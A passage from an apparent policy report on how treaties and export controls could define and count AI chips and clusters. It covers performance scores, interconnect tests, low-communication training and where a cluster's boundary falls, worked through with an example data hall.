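A per-chip threshold doesn't limit how many chips below it an operator can own. The 1.3 million H20s on order in 2025 had a combined TPP of about 3.1 billion, about the same as 195,000 H100s. A declaration that used the criteria in entry 3A090 would list none of them.

Nvidia's RTX 4090D, a gaming card for China, is another example. It has 456 working tensor cores, compared with 512 on the RTX 4090. At the same clock speed, that lowers the TPP from 5,285 to 4,707, about 2 percent below the main threshold. The marketing clause then excludes it. An operator would need about 3,440 of these cards to match the TPP of group A's 1,024 H100s. Matching the H100s in a training run would be harder, because training also depends on the links between chips.

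Adding up the scores would help only if the sum included chips below the single-chip threshold, and the 12,000,000 limit in the November 2026 rule does not include them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the license requirement applies to listed chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. A data center could exceed 12,000,000 with 5,068 H20s, but if it used no listed equipment, this requirement would not apply at any size. BIS can still impose other requirements by notifying a company.

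A rule could instead require operators to declare the total TPP of all their accelerators above a much lower floor. If the floor were 1,600, the lowest TPP in the US entry, the sum would include the H20, the RTX 4090D and the RTX 3090. The operator of the example hall would have to report 3,048 chips with a total TPP of about 32.1 million.

### Ordinary processors above the line

CSET checked more than 900 AI chip products against the US thresholds and found that the thresholds cover some CPUs (central processing units), the general-purpose processors that run a computer's operating system. BIS probably never meant to control these chips. It left CPUs out of the example chip types in that control entry, though it named them in another entry for slower chips. CSET infers that BIS either did not intend to control CPUs or did not expect any to reach the threshold for years.

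The entry's wording nonetheless applies to any chip that is fast enough. CSET found that three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy processor and Tesla's D1 may need a full license for sale to China, and that 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors appear to fall in the lower band. The Xeons are a better example of over-counting than the D1, which Tesla built to train neural networks. Makers have been adding circuits to their CPUs that multiply tables of numbers, and these circuits account for most of the score.

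Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+ has 64 cores, each of which can do 2,048 operations on 8-bit numbers per clock cycle. With all cores running at their boost speed of 2.9 billion cycles per second, it does about 380 trillion operations per second and has a TPP of 3,041. Its two dies total about 1,526 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.0, which puts it in paragraph .b. At the base speed of 1.9 billion cycles per second, its TPP is 1,992 and its density is 1.3, so the processor falls outside the entry.

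CSET used the boost clock speed where a maker published one, following BIS's instruction to use the theoretical maximum. But it notes that BIS has given no specific guidance on CPU clock speeds, and that CPU makers rarely publish operations per second. It also could not find the die area of some products. An inspector scoring a CPU would often have to do the calculation herself and defend her choices to the operator.

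In the example hall, the H100s in groups A and B fill 192 servers, and such servers usually have two CPUs each. If all of those CPUs were 8592+ processors, the declaration would grow by 384 chips, or almost a fifth, but its total TPP would rise by only 4 percent. These CPUs mainly prepare data for the H100s, so a cap on training would not need to count them. CSET notes that the South Korean company Naver has replaced Nvidia GPUs with Xeons for some AI applications, so an agreement on deployment might have a reason to count them.

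CSET expects US companies to respond to the controls by disabling the matrix circuits in CPUs for China. Intel previously disabled a set of vector instructions on its 2021 Alder Lake processors, first through microcode, the low-level software inside the chip, and later physically. An operator might be able to reverse a software change, so a declaration rule should require the operator to score a chip as if all its circuits were active, except those the maker has permanently disabled.

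### How the US replaced an earlier formula

BIS has already had to abandon one performance measure, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which it used for more than a decade to rate whole computers in millions of theoretical operations per second. BIS (2006) replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) after the 40 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed to the change in December 2005.

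CTP included operations on short numbers, for which cheap processors by then had special multimedia instructions. BIS found that counting these operations overstated the scientific computing ability of such machines by as much as a factor of two. As a result, CTP did not adequately separate clusters of ordinary processors from the expensive vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and mattered most for national security.

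APP counts only 64-bit arithmetic. It multiplies a processor's speed by 0.9 if it is a vector processor and by 0.3 if not. BIS called these weights a rough approximation of how the two types compare in performance on real work. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second.

AI made short numbers important again, and TPP fully counts the operations that BIS removed in 2006. An MI300A in group C is 1.8 times as fast as an H100 at 64-bit work, but the two chips have equal TPP. APP would be a reasonable way to find the machines best suited to simulating a weapon, but a poor way to find AI chips. A measure can therefore go out of date when the important work changes, even if its threshold has kept up with faster chips.

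BIS also rejected several other replacements for CTP. Some people had proposed counting the processors in a computer instead of using a formula, and others had proposed adding memory or interconnect bandwidth. BIS wrote that all of these ideas either "raised definitional problems" or required even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did. Counting processors would also have treated slow and fast chips as equal. In the example hall, it would rank the 1,000 gaming cards in group E almost level with the 1,024 H100s in group A.

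The objection to memory bandwidth is weaker today. In 2006 BIS was rating complete computers, whose memory could differ between installations. An AI accelerator usually comes with its memory attached, so its bandwidth is fixed, and the maker normally publishes it. BIS has also now defined memory bandwidth.

### Fixed thresholds, scheduled revisions and named lists

If a treaty fixes its threshold permanently, the declaration will cover more ordinary chips each year. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center GPUs doubled every 1.43 years. If consumer chips improved at that pace, the successor to a chip with a TPP of 1,200 today would exceed 4,800 in less than three years.

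Whether the threshold should rise as chips improve depends on the purpose of the list. If an agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a chip that could help break the ban in 2026 could still do so in 2036, however slow it looked by then. Raising the threshold would remove it from the declaration for no good reason. BIS raised its export control limits in 2006 partly because China already had powerful clusters of ordinary processors, so there was little point in refusing to sell it similar ones. That reasoning doesn't apply to an inventory, which is still useful when everyone can buy the chips.

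A memory threshold would need fewer revisions. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth took 3.29 to 3.41 years to double. At that rate, bandwidth rises a little more than twofold in four years, while computing speed rises about sevenfold. The gap has been smaller in Nvidia's recent top products. From the A100 of 2020 to the B200 of 2024, speed grew about sevenfold and bandwidth about fourfold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

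Scheduled revisions would let a threshold follow the technology, but they take time. The US review that led to APP included an assessment in 2004, and the new formula took effect in April 2006. US law also required the President to report to Congress 60 days before changing the level for some countries. At the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, chips become about 2.6 times as fast in two years.

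Officials can also forget to update some thresholds. According to the 2006 rule, BIS repeatedly overlooked a limit of 500 million operations per second in a provision on license processing while raising the main limit. Another entry still had a threshold of 6 million, roughly the performance of Intel's 386, a processor from 1985. A treaty could avoid this by putting every threshold in one annex and giving a technical body the power to amend it.

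Revising a threshold works better for a declaration than for an export control. When the US government imposed the H20 license requirement in 2025, about a million of the chips were already in China, and the requirement could not bring them back. If a declaration authority changes its threshold, operators can add chips they already own in the next update to their declarations.

An authority could also publish a list of chips by name. Operators would then only have to check model numbers, with no disputes over clock speed or die area, and the authority could add a chip such as the H20 in one line. But a new chip would not be declarable until someone added it, and a company that designs chips for its own data centers may never announce them. Makers could also release slightly altered models under new names. The Chemical Weapons Convention names chemicals in three schedules for declaration and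 inspection but defines chemical weapons by their purpose, so a new poison made as a weapon is illegal even if no schedule names it. The 2025 H20 notice also went beyond the chip it named, covering others with similar bandwidth.

### What the score does well

Despite these errors, a performance score has an advantage the other tests can't easily match. Its inputs come from the chip's manufacturer, so it does not depend on what the operator says about its work. To hide an H100, the operator would have to hide the chip itself or pass it off as another model.

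The score also applies to chips that are not running. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter mainland China, according to Reuters reporting in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). They had no workload to inspect and may not have been part of any cluster, but each had a TPP of 15,824.

The manufacturer could still publish a false or incomplete datasheet. For exports under the January 2026 policy, BIS requires an independent US laboratory to confirm each shipment's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. The laboratory may test a representative sample that it chooses itself. An inspector could use the same method on chips from a data center. If a chip ran faster than its declared peak, the declaration would be false, but a slower result would prove much less because real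 programs seldom reach the theoretical maximum.

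## Can the links between chips show which ones count?

An H100 has the same performance score in a shipping crate as in a training cluster. But a large training run needs hundreds or thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so a definition could be based on fast links between chips instead. The US added a test of this kind to its export controls in October 2022 and dropped it a year later.

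### What the chips have to send each other

Operators usually train many copies of a model at once, each on its own group of chips and with its own share of the text. After every step, the chips average the copies' changes to the weights (the gradients) to keep the copies identical. A large model won't fit on one chip, so several chips often share each layer and must exchange intermediate results, called activations, while computing it.

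Suppose group A's 1,024 H100s are training a model with 70 billion weights in 80 layers, and each layer passes 8,192 numbers per token to the next. The operator splits each copy of the model across four eight-chip servers, so there are 32 copies, and each training step covers 2 million tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, or 8.4 × 10^17 operations per step. At 40 percent of peak speed, group A does the arithmetic for each step in about 2.1 seconds.

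A copy's gradient takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, or 4.4 gigabytes for each of its 32 chips. With the usual averaging method, each chip sends almost twice its share, about 8.5 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit network port carries 50 gigabytes per second each way, so sending this takes 0.17 seconds. On a 10-gigabit connection it would take 6.8 seconds, and the chips would be idle most of the time.

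The activations are a much heavier load. Each server handles 20 layers, and its eight chips add up partial results four times per layer. With 62,500 tokens per copy, each chip sends about 143 gigabytes per step. An H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second over NVLink, so this takes 0.32 seconds. Over the 400-gigabit network it would take 2.9 seconds, which is longer than the arithmetic takes.

Operators therefore split layers only among chips with very fast links and send gradients over the slower network. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) attribute the industry's use of expensive, tightly connected clusters to this need to communicate at every step.

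### Links within a rack and across a hall

The table compares the two kinds of link. All the speeds are per chip and count both directions.

| Link | What it connects | Gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, H100 (2022) | 8 chips in a server | 900 |
| NVLink, B200 (2024) | 8 chips in a server, or 72 of a sister model in a rack | 1,800 |
| NVLink, Rubin (2026) | 72 chips in a rack | 3,600 |
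| Infinity Fabric, AMD MI300A (2023) | 4 chips in a server | 768 |
| Google's own links, Ironwood TPU (2025) | Up to 9,216 chips | 1,200 |
| InfiniBand or Ethernet, 400-gigabit port | Servers across a hall | 100 |
| InfiniBand or Ethernet, 800-gigabit port | Servers across a hall | 200 |

Ethernet is the usual standard for computer networks, and InfiniBand is an alternative designed for large clusters. Both now come in 800-gigabit-per-second versions, so a rule that named only InfiniBand would miss many AI clusters.

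Vendors usually quote network speeds in gigabits in one direction and chip-to-chip speeds in gigabytes in both directions. An H100's NVLink is nine times as fast as its network port, though the quoted figures of 900 and 400 suggest a ratio of about two to one. A rule has to specify the unit along with the number, and whether it covers one direction or both.

Google's design also makes it hard to base a test on the type of link. Its chip-to-chip links run between racks, so they fill the roles of both NVLink and a data-center network.

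### The 600-gigabyte test

The original version of export control entry 3A090, which took effect on October 21, 2022, covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. First, its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by their bit length had to reach 4,800. This measure was a forerunner of TPP. Second, the chip had to have, or be "programmable to have", a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second across all inputs and outputs in both directions, excluding connections to working memory. Because of the word "programmable", a maker could not avoid the rule by shipping a fast chip with a software setting that slowed its links.

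Fortune (2023) explained that the White House focused on fast chip-to-chip links because they make chips especially suitable for networking in data centers and supercomputers.

A month after the rule came out, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering the A800 in China as a replacement for the A100, its leading data-center chip at the time. The A100 had 600 gigabytes per second of NVLink. According to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022), the A800's links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, and the company said the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the US test. Nvidia's datasheet also lists 400. Lenovo Press, which publishes specifications for Lenovo's servers, gives the A800 a speed of 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which matches the A100. Multiplying the speed by 16 gives a score of 4,992, so only the slower links kept the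 A800 off the list.

Nvidia then did the same with the H100, which it modified for export to China as the H800. Asia Financial reported in March 2023 that an industry source had told Reuters the H800's transfer rate was about half the H100's. Nvidia's specification for the H800 was 400 gigabytes per second. Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* reported that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the chip.

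An analyst at CCS Insight told Reuters that the A800's slower links were a clear downgrade for a data center that uses thousands of chips together. In the example above, if group A had H800s, each chip could send 200 gigabytes per second instead of 450, and sending the activations would take 0.72 seconds per step instead of 0.32. If the chips can't compute while they communicate, a step would take about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.6. An operator could make up most of the lost time with about 15 percent more chips.

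The Chinese company DeepSeek has since shown that H800s were adequate for serious work. It used 2,048 of them to train V3, a model with 671 billion weights that it released in December 2024.

### Why BIS dropped the test

In October 2023 BIS removed the link test and added performance density. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the press release for the change, attributes it to public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the first rule's effect on national security. In the rule itself, BIS (2023) wrote that it had learned that some unlisted chips "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the listed ones. The A800 and H800 fit that description, and their TPP alone put both in paragraph .a of the new entry.

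The published rule is inconsistent about the transfer rate. When a commenter asked how to calculate it, BIS replied that it was keeping the measure in the revised entry. But the revised entry contains no such measure, and BIS said in its press release that it had removed it, so the reply looks like a drafting error.

The 2022 test was easy to avoid because a chip had to pass both parts to be listed, so a designer could reduce whichever property mattered less to customers. If passing either part were enough, the H800 would have been listed, but so would many chips that have nothing to do with AI. Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+, the server processor from the previous section, has 80 PCIe lanes, which together carry about 640 gigabytes per second. The chips inside network switches carry far more. When a commenter asked about components for routers and switches, BIS answered that it had not intended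 the 2022 controls to cover telecommunications equipment.

In 2022, BIS used an either-or test for a lower tier of chips, listing any that could do at least 8 trillion operations per second or had a transfer rate of at least 150 gigabytes per second. These chips needed a license only for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, so the broad definition put little burden on exporters.

Links still matter indirectly in the current rule. CSET says BIS and compliance lawyers look for features such as a high-bandwidth connection socket when they decide whether a maker designed a chip for data centers. The RTX 3090s in group E have a connector that joins two cards at 112.5 gigabytes per second. Nvidia intended the connector for workstations, but it gives an inspector some reason to question excluding these cards. CSET also notes that a company can't avoid the threshold by putting several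 weaker chips on one circuit board, because the exporter has to calculate TPP and density for the whole board.

### Supercomputers and chatbots use the same links

A fast network does not show that a group of chips is training a model. In a weather simulation, for example, each chip calculates conditions in one block of the atmosphere and, at every time step, sends the values at the block's edges to the chips handling neighboring blocks. A delay anywhere holds up the whole forecast, so the network has to be fast. Supercomputer centers bought InfiniBand for this kind of work long before AI companies did. The Alps system in Lugano runs weather forecasts and AI training on the same network.

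Group C's MI300As would normally have a network of this quality. El Capitan, the US nuclear weapons laboratories' supercomputer, uses the same chip, with one 200-gigabit port per chip. At that speed, each chip could send the 8.5 gigabytes of gradients from the example in 0.34 seconds, so a network built for physics could support a training run.

Inference now also needs fast links. A model the size of DeepSeek's V3 takes up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, but the eight H100s in a server have only 640 gigabytes in total. An operator has to split such a model across servers or use a larger rack, and the chips then exchange activations for every token they generate. Some operators also process prompts on one set of chips and generate the answers on another, so they have to send each user's processed conversation over the network. The 1,000-token conversation from the previous section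 would cross a 400-gigabit link in about 7 milliseconds.

Links between chips are better evidence of what the chips could do together than of what they are doing. Even as evidence of capability, links can quickly become outdated because the operator can change them. If group B's servers have only a slow network, the operator could add faster network cards, cables and switches without replacing any accelerators.

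### Training over slow links

Researchers have also found ways to train with much less communication. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then share only the total changes in their weights, average those changes and continue training from the result.

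*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives the bandwidth needed to train a 5-billion-weight model across two data centers when each step includes one second of computing. To keep the chips computing 90 percent of the time, ordinary training needs 183 gigabits per second and Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3, or 0.75 if it sends the weight changes as 4-bit numbers. The figures are plausible. A gradient for 5 billion weights is 80 gigabits at 16 bits each, so chips that spent half their time sending it would need about 80 gigabits per second, close to the paper's figure of 85.

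Less communication can produce a worse model. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-weight model on connections of 100 and 200 megabits per second, similar to home internet. With DiLoCo and eight participants at 100 megabits, the chips were computing only 36 percent of the time when participants shared updates every 100 steps. Sharing every 1,000 steps raised that to 85 percent, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 18.7 to 28.2. The paper's own method reduces the waiting by letting participants communicate while they compute.

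Several groups have used such methods for larger models. The table gives the largest public runs, with rough operation counts calculated from the number of weights and tokens.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Psyche Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 |

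Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest collaborative run of its kind by both compute and model size. *DiLoCoX* (2025) had reported training a 107-billion-weight model over a 1-gigabit network and claimed a record. Both claims can be right only if the earlier run does not count as a collaboration across the internet.

In the Covenant-72B run, each participant trained for 30 steps, then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 weight changes, each as a 2-bit value with a 12-bit position. For 72 billion weights, it sent about 2 gigabytes per round and carried the remaining changes forward to the next round. Sending full gradients would have taken 144 gigabytes per step, or about 4,300 gigabytes over the same 30 steps.

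The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary cluster on nearly twice as many tokens. The model did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests, and Lidin and colleagues say the comparison is not fully controlled. Llama 2 also dates from 2023 and is far behind the best models of 2026. The run used about half of the 10^24 operations at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training. Group A could do the same work in about two weeks at 40 percent of peak speed.

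These results partly support Harack and colleagues' assumption that developers will be able to spread training over many sites. They also mean that a test based on the network between servers would miss some machines capable of joint training. Links inside the server are harder to do without. Each participant in Covenant-72B had to supply at least eight Nvidia B200s, and the model was split across those eight chips at every step.

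### Checking or limiting links in hardware

Group A needs at least 1,024 fast network ports, plus matching cables and racks of switches, and an inspector can count them. She can't easily tell whether the operator will add or remove cables after she leaves.

Some researchers would therefore build the check into the equipment. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes encrypting the connections between components. In one version, each chip would hold a secret key, and two chips could exchange data only after confirming each other's identity. The record of these confirmations would show which chips belong to a cluster. The same mechanism could cap the number of chips in a cluster, which would block large training runs but allow smaller jobs.

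Parts of such a mechanism exist. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, can encrypt data on NVLink to protect cloud customers' secrets, but Nvidia did not design this feature to report a cluster's size to an outsider. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that some mechanisms might need only changes to firmware, the low-level software in the equipment. Their report, which came out of a workshop in August 2024, treats most of the subject as open research. A mechanism would have to work with companies' different cluster designs, protect their trade secrets, and survive physical tampering, possibly by a state. New hardware takes years to reach customers, and the H100s and gaming cards already in the example hall would not have it.

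A cap on the number of linked chips would also have to cover ordinary network cards. Otherwise an operator could form several permitted clusters and train across them with a low-communication method. A bandwidth cap would have to be very low to stop this. Over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, a Covenant-72B participant could upload its 2 gigabytes of changes in about 16 seconds and download changes from ten others in less than 3 minutes. The 30 training steps before the upload would take about 12 minutes at 40 percent of peak speed.

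At 1 megabit per second, the upload alone would take more than four hours. A server that generates 10,000 tokens of text per second sends out only about 0.3 megabits per second, so it could still serve users under that limit. But loading a new 140-gigabyte model would take 13 days, and the operator could not split a large model across servers. This limit might suit a hall that only serves text, but it would suit few other halls.

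### Links in the example hall

The next table applies the October 2022 test to the hall. Each transfer rate includes the chip's PCIe connection as well as its faster links, as BIS's wording required. The last column shows a plausible network for each group, because the earlier description specified only that group A's network was fast.

| Group | Chip | Transfer rate (gigabytes per second) | Listed in 2022? | Network per chip |
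|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | H100 | 1,028 | Yes | 400 gigabits |
| B | H100 | 1,028 | Yes | 25 gigabits |
| C | MI300A | 1,024 | Yes | 200 gigabits |
| D | L40S | 64 | No | 25 gigabits |
| E | RTX 3090 | 176 | No | 1 gigabit or less |
| F | Bitcoin chip | Under 1 | No | Almost none |

The operator would declare 1,792 chips with a total TPP of 28.3 million, about 95 percent of the total under the current US definition. The difference comes from the L40S, which has no NVLink. Its connection is slower than the RTX 3090's, even though Nvidia sells the L40S for AI work in data centers.

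The two definitions would no longer agree if the operator had bought H800s for groups A and B. Those 1,536 chips would have the same TPP as before, but none would be declarable. The declaration would include only the 256 MI300As, which are running physics simulations.

The link test did help with group F. In 2022, BIS counted bitwise operations, which make up much of Bitcoin's hash, toward the performance figure. Read literally, that rule could put a Bitcoin chip many times over 4,800, and only its slow links would keep it off the list. BIS now counts only multiply-accumulates, which excludes such chips without a link test.

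A test of the network between servers would give a different list. With a threshold of 100 gigabits per chip, the operator would declare groups A and C, a total of 1,280 chips, and leave out the 512 H100s in group B. At 25 gigabits per chip, group B would need about 2.7 seconds to share 8.5 gigabytes of gradients, which would badly slow a normal training run. If the groups shared changes only once every 30 steps, as in Covenant-72B, the delay would average less than a tenth of a second per step, even without compression. The operator could then use all 1,536 H100s on one model without changing any cables. BIS's November 2026 rule accounts for such arrangements by adding up the TPP of "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, according to National Law Review.

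## How large must a cluster be before it counts, and where does it end?

Declaring every accelerator would include single cards in university offices, so most proposals set a minimum size for a cluster. The published minimums run from 16 H100s to about 100,000. A minimum also requires a rule for where a cluster ends. The 1,024 H100s in group A of the example hall are one cluster if the rule adds up everything on a fast network, but 128 clusters if it counts each server separately.

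### The published thresholds

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told companies to report the location and total computing power of their large computing clusters. The order counted a cluster as large if its machines were in a single data center, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second for training AI. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule requiring regular reports, which kept the 10^20 figure and raised the network threshold to 300 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had adopted the proposal.

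The order did not specify how many bits an operation has. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so the threshold is about 51,000 H100s at 8 bits and 101,000 at 16. A threshold in TPP avoids this problem.

The smallest threshold is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, which would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a group of other chips can be expressed as a number of H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have a combined TPP of 253,184. It would take 107 H20s to exceed that TPP, but only 14 to exceed the 16 H100s in both memory capacity and memory bandwidth.

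Baker and colleagues cover only operations that use thousands of AI chips for several months. On the lowest reading, that means 1,000 chips, or about 15.8 million TPP if they are H100s.

The November 2026 export rule sets a limit of 12,000,000 TPP for customers from China and certain other countries. That comes to 758 H100s, 334 B200s or five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks, according to National Law Review. With the H100 score of 15,824 used here, the 759th chip exceeds the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the bureau never enforced, allowed each customer 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, or about 1,700 H100s.

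| Rule or proposal | Stated size | Aggregate TPP | H100-equivalents | What counts as one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | More than 16 H100-equivalents | 253,184 | 16 | Chips kept together outside a monitored facility |
| US export rule (November 2026) | 12,000,000 TPP | 12 million | 758 | A data center or several linked ones |
| Baker and colleagues (2025) | Thousands of chips for months | 15.8 million or more | 1,000 or more | One operation |
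| US executive order (2023, revoked) | 10^20 operations per second | 0.8 to 1.6 billion | 51,000 to 101,000 | One site, links above 100 gigabits |
| BIS proposal (2024, not adopted) | 10^20 operations per second | 0.8 to 1.6 billion | 51,000 to 101,000 | Links above 300 gigabits |

The example hall has an aggregate TPP of 32.1 million, which is at most 4 percent of what the executive order required but about 127 times the limit in the draft treaty.

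### How long a cluster needs to reach a training limit

One way to judge these sizes is to ask how quickly each cluster could complete a training run that an agreement restricts:

time = operations in the run / (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves on a real job. At 50% utilization and 16-bit precision, 16 H100s do 16 × 989 trillion × 0.5, or about 7.9 × 10^15, operations per second. They need about 15 days to do 10^22 operations. A run of 10^24 operations takes 100 times as long, about four years.

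The draft by Scher and colleagues bans runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The executive order had a separate reporting requirement for runs above 10^26. The table shows how long a cluster would take to reach each limit at half utilization.

| Cluster | 10^22 operations | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | 234 days | 64 years | 6,400 years |
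| 16 H100s (draft treaty) | 15 days | 4 years | 400 years |
| 64 H100s | 3.7 days | 1 year | 100 years |
| 759 H100s (November 2026 rule) | 7.4 hours | 31 days | 8.4 years |
| 1,024 H100s (group A) | 5.5 hours | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 101,000 H100s (executive order) | 3 minutes | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

An operator who trains with 8-bit numbers, as some developers now do, could halve all of these times.

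The executive order set separate reporting thresholds for clusters and training runs, and a company could have trained a reportable model on a cluster too small to report. A cluster just large enough to report could finish a reportable 10^26-operation training run in about three weeks, while one half that size would need six or seven. The government would have learned about the largest clusters, but for runs on smaller ones it would have depended on the company to report the run itself.

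The draft treaty's 16-chip threshold suits the ban on runs above 10^24 operations much better. An undeclared cluster at that threshold would have to run for four years to reach the limit, so other states would have that long to notice it. But no practical size threshold is small enough for the lower limit of 10^22 operations, because 16 H100s can pass it in about two weeks and a single H100 can in eight months. To learn about runs of that size, an authority would need something besides a list of clusters, such as whistleblowers.

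The November 2026 limit falls between the two. BIS says the rule targets computing on a scale that can train or run advanced models. In about four months, a cluster of 759 H100s could do 4 × 10^24 operations, roughly the number Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025.

### Is 16 chips too low?

A commenter on an online forum wrote that the draft's 16-chip threshold seemed too low. According to an estimate the commenter cited, the largest training runs used about 5 × 10^26 operations. At half utilization, 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to do that many, longer than any ban would last. The commenter proposed allowing enough chips to reach the frontier in about 50 years. If better algorithms cut the operations needed tenfold, to 5 × 10^25, that would be about 64 H100s. The commenter added that 16 H100s don't have enough memory for a frontier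 training run.

One of the authors replied that most of the disagreement came from the choice of limit, since the draft's 10^24 operations is 500 times smaller than 5 × 10^26. The author also recommended using the H100's 8-bit speed because developers have begun training at 8 bits. On those assumptions, 64 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in six months.

The reply holds up if 10^24 is the right limit. If only models at today's frontier are dangerous, a 16-chip limit is far stricter than necessary. Scher and colleagues write that they chose low limits because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities. They also call many of their numbers best guesses that would need further study.

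The tenfold allowance for better algorithms looks too small. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to train a model to a given ability fall by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes about two years, not 50. After four years, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need about 1.2 × 10^22, and 16 H100s could train it in 18 days.

A fixed threshold would therefore weaken quickly. To keep the same protection, the authority would have to lower it from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year and 2 after two, and by the third year a single H100 would exceed it. Progress can also come in jumps. The same research estimates that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that produces such gains, partly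 so that monitoring doesn't have to extend to home computers. Without that prohibition, or if researchers got around it, the case for a 16-chip threshold would last only a few years.

The memory objection is weaker. At 16 bits, the weights of a model as large as DeepSeek's V3 take up about 1,340 gigabytes, more than the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on 16 H100s. But an operator can keep part of the model in the servers' ordinary memory and accept slower training, or train a smaller model for longer.

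### Where a cluster ends

A size threshold has to add up the chips in something, and drafters can choose a building, a network, an owner or a job.

**Building.** An inspector can see where a building ends, and the chips inside count whether or not anyone has plugged them in. Under this rule, the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 would count as a very large group, though they formed no cluster. The drawback is that a building can contain unrelated machines, because some data centers rent floor space to many companies. If 100 tenants each keep four H100s in the same building, the total is 25 times the draft treaty's limit, and the landlord may have no access to the tenants' locked cages.

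BIS has also used electric power as a sign of a building's size. Its May 2025 guidance told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so after cooling, 10 megawatts can run roughly 7,000 H100s, whose combined TPP is nine times the 12,000,000 limit. The example hall would draw about 6 megawatts, half of it for the Bitcoin machines in group F. An authority that looked only at power would overlook the hall, though its AI chips have more than twice the November 2026 TPP limit.

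**Network.** A boundary based on the network matches what the chips could do together, but the result depends heavily on the wording. Group B's H100s have 25 gigabits per second of network bandwidth each, or 200 per eight-chip server. A threshold of 100 gigabits excludes group B if it applies to each chip, but includes all 512 of its chips if it applies to each server. A threshold of 300 gigabits excludes group B either way, but includes group C's simulation chips, which have 200 gigabits each and 800 per four-chip server, if it applies to each server.

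The executive order covered machines that were "transitively connected", meaning that a chain of fast links runs between any two of them. That wording stops an operator from arguing that two servers are separate because they connect through a switch. But it could also treat clusters that barely communicate as one. If the operator ran a single 400-gigabit cable between the switches of groups A and C, all 1,280 chips would be transitively connected, even though the cable provides only about 0.3 gigabits per chip. Requiring a minimum bandwidth per chip between any two halves of the cluster would avoid this.

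**Owner.** Counting all the chips a company owns would catch an operator that spreads them over many small sites. A telecoms company with 12 H100s at each of 200 sites has 2,400 in total, but no site exceeds the draft treaty's limit. The authority would have to trace companies to their parents to stop owners from avoiding the limit by dividing chips among subsidiaries. BIS faces the same problem with customers. According to National Law Review, the BIS rule covers indirect ownership so that companies can't avoid its limit through restructurings or spinoffs.

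**Job.** For a cap on training, the ideal boundary is the set of chips that work on the same model. But that set can change overnight if the operator gives a job more chips, and the authority can identify it only if it knows what the chips are doing. An operator could also move a model between clusters, training it on 16 H100s in one city for ten days, then copying the weights to 16 H100s in another city and training for ten more. Each site would do about 6.8 × 10^21 operations, below the 10^22 limit, but the model would have received 1.4 × 10^22. Moving the model hides the total without speeding up the training, so a run of 10^24 operations would still take four years on 16 H100s at a time.

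The next table applies each boundary to the hall's 2,048 chips that meet the US definition (groups A to D). It assumes one company owns group A, another owns group B, and the operator owns the rest. Groups B and D consist of eight-chip servers that each work alone. Group C is running 16 separate simulations on 16 chips each, and its network is not linked to group A's. The network row uses a threshold of 100 gigabits per chip.

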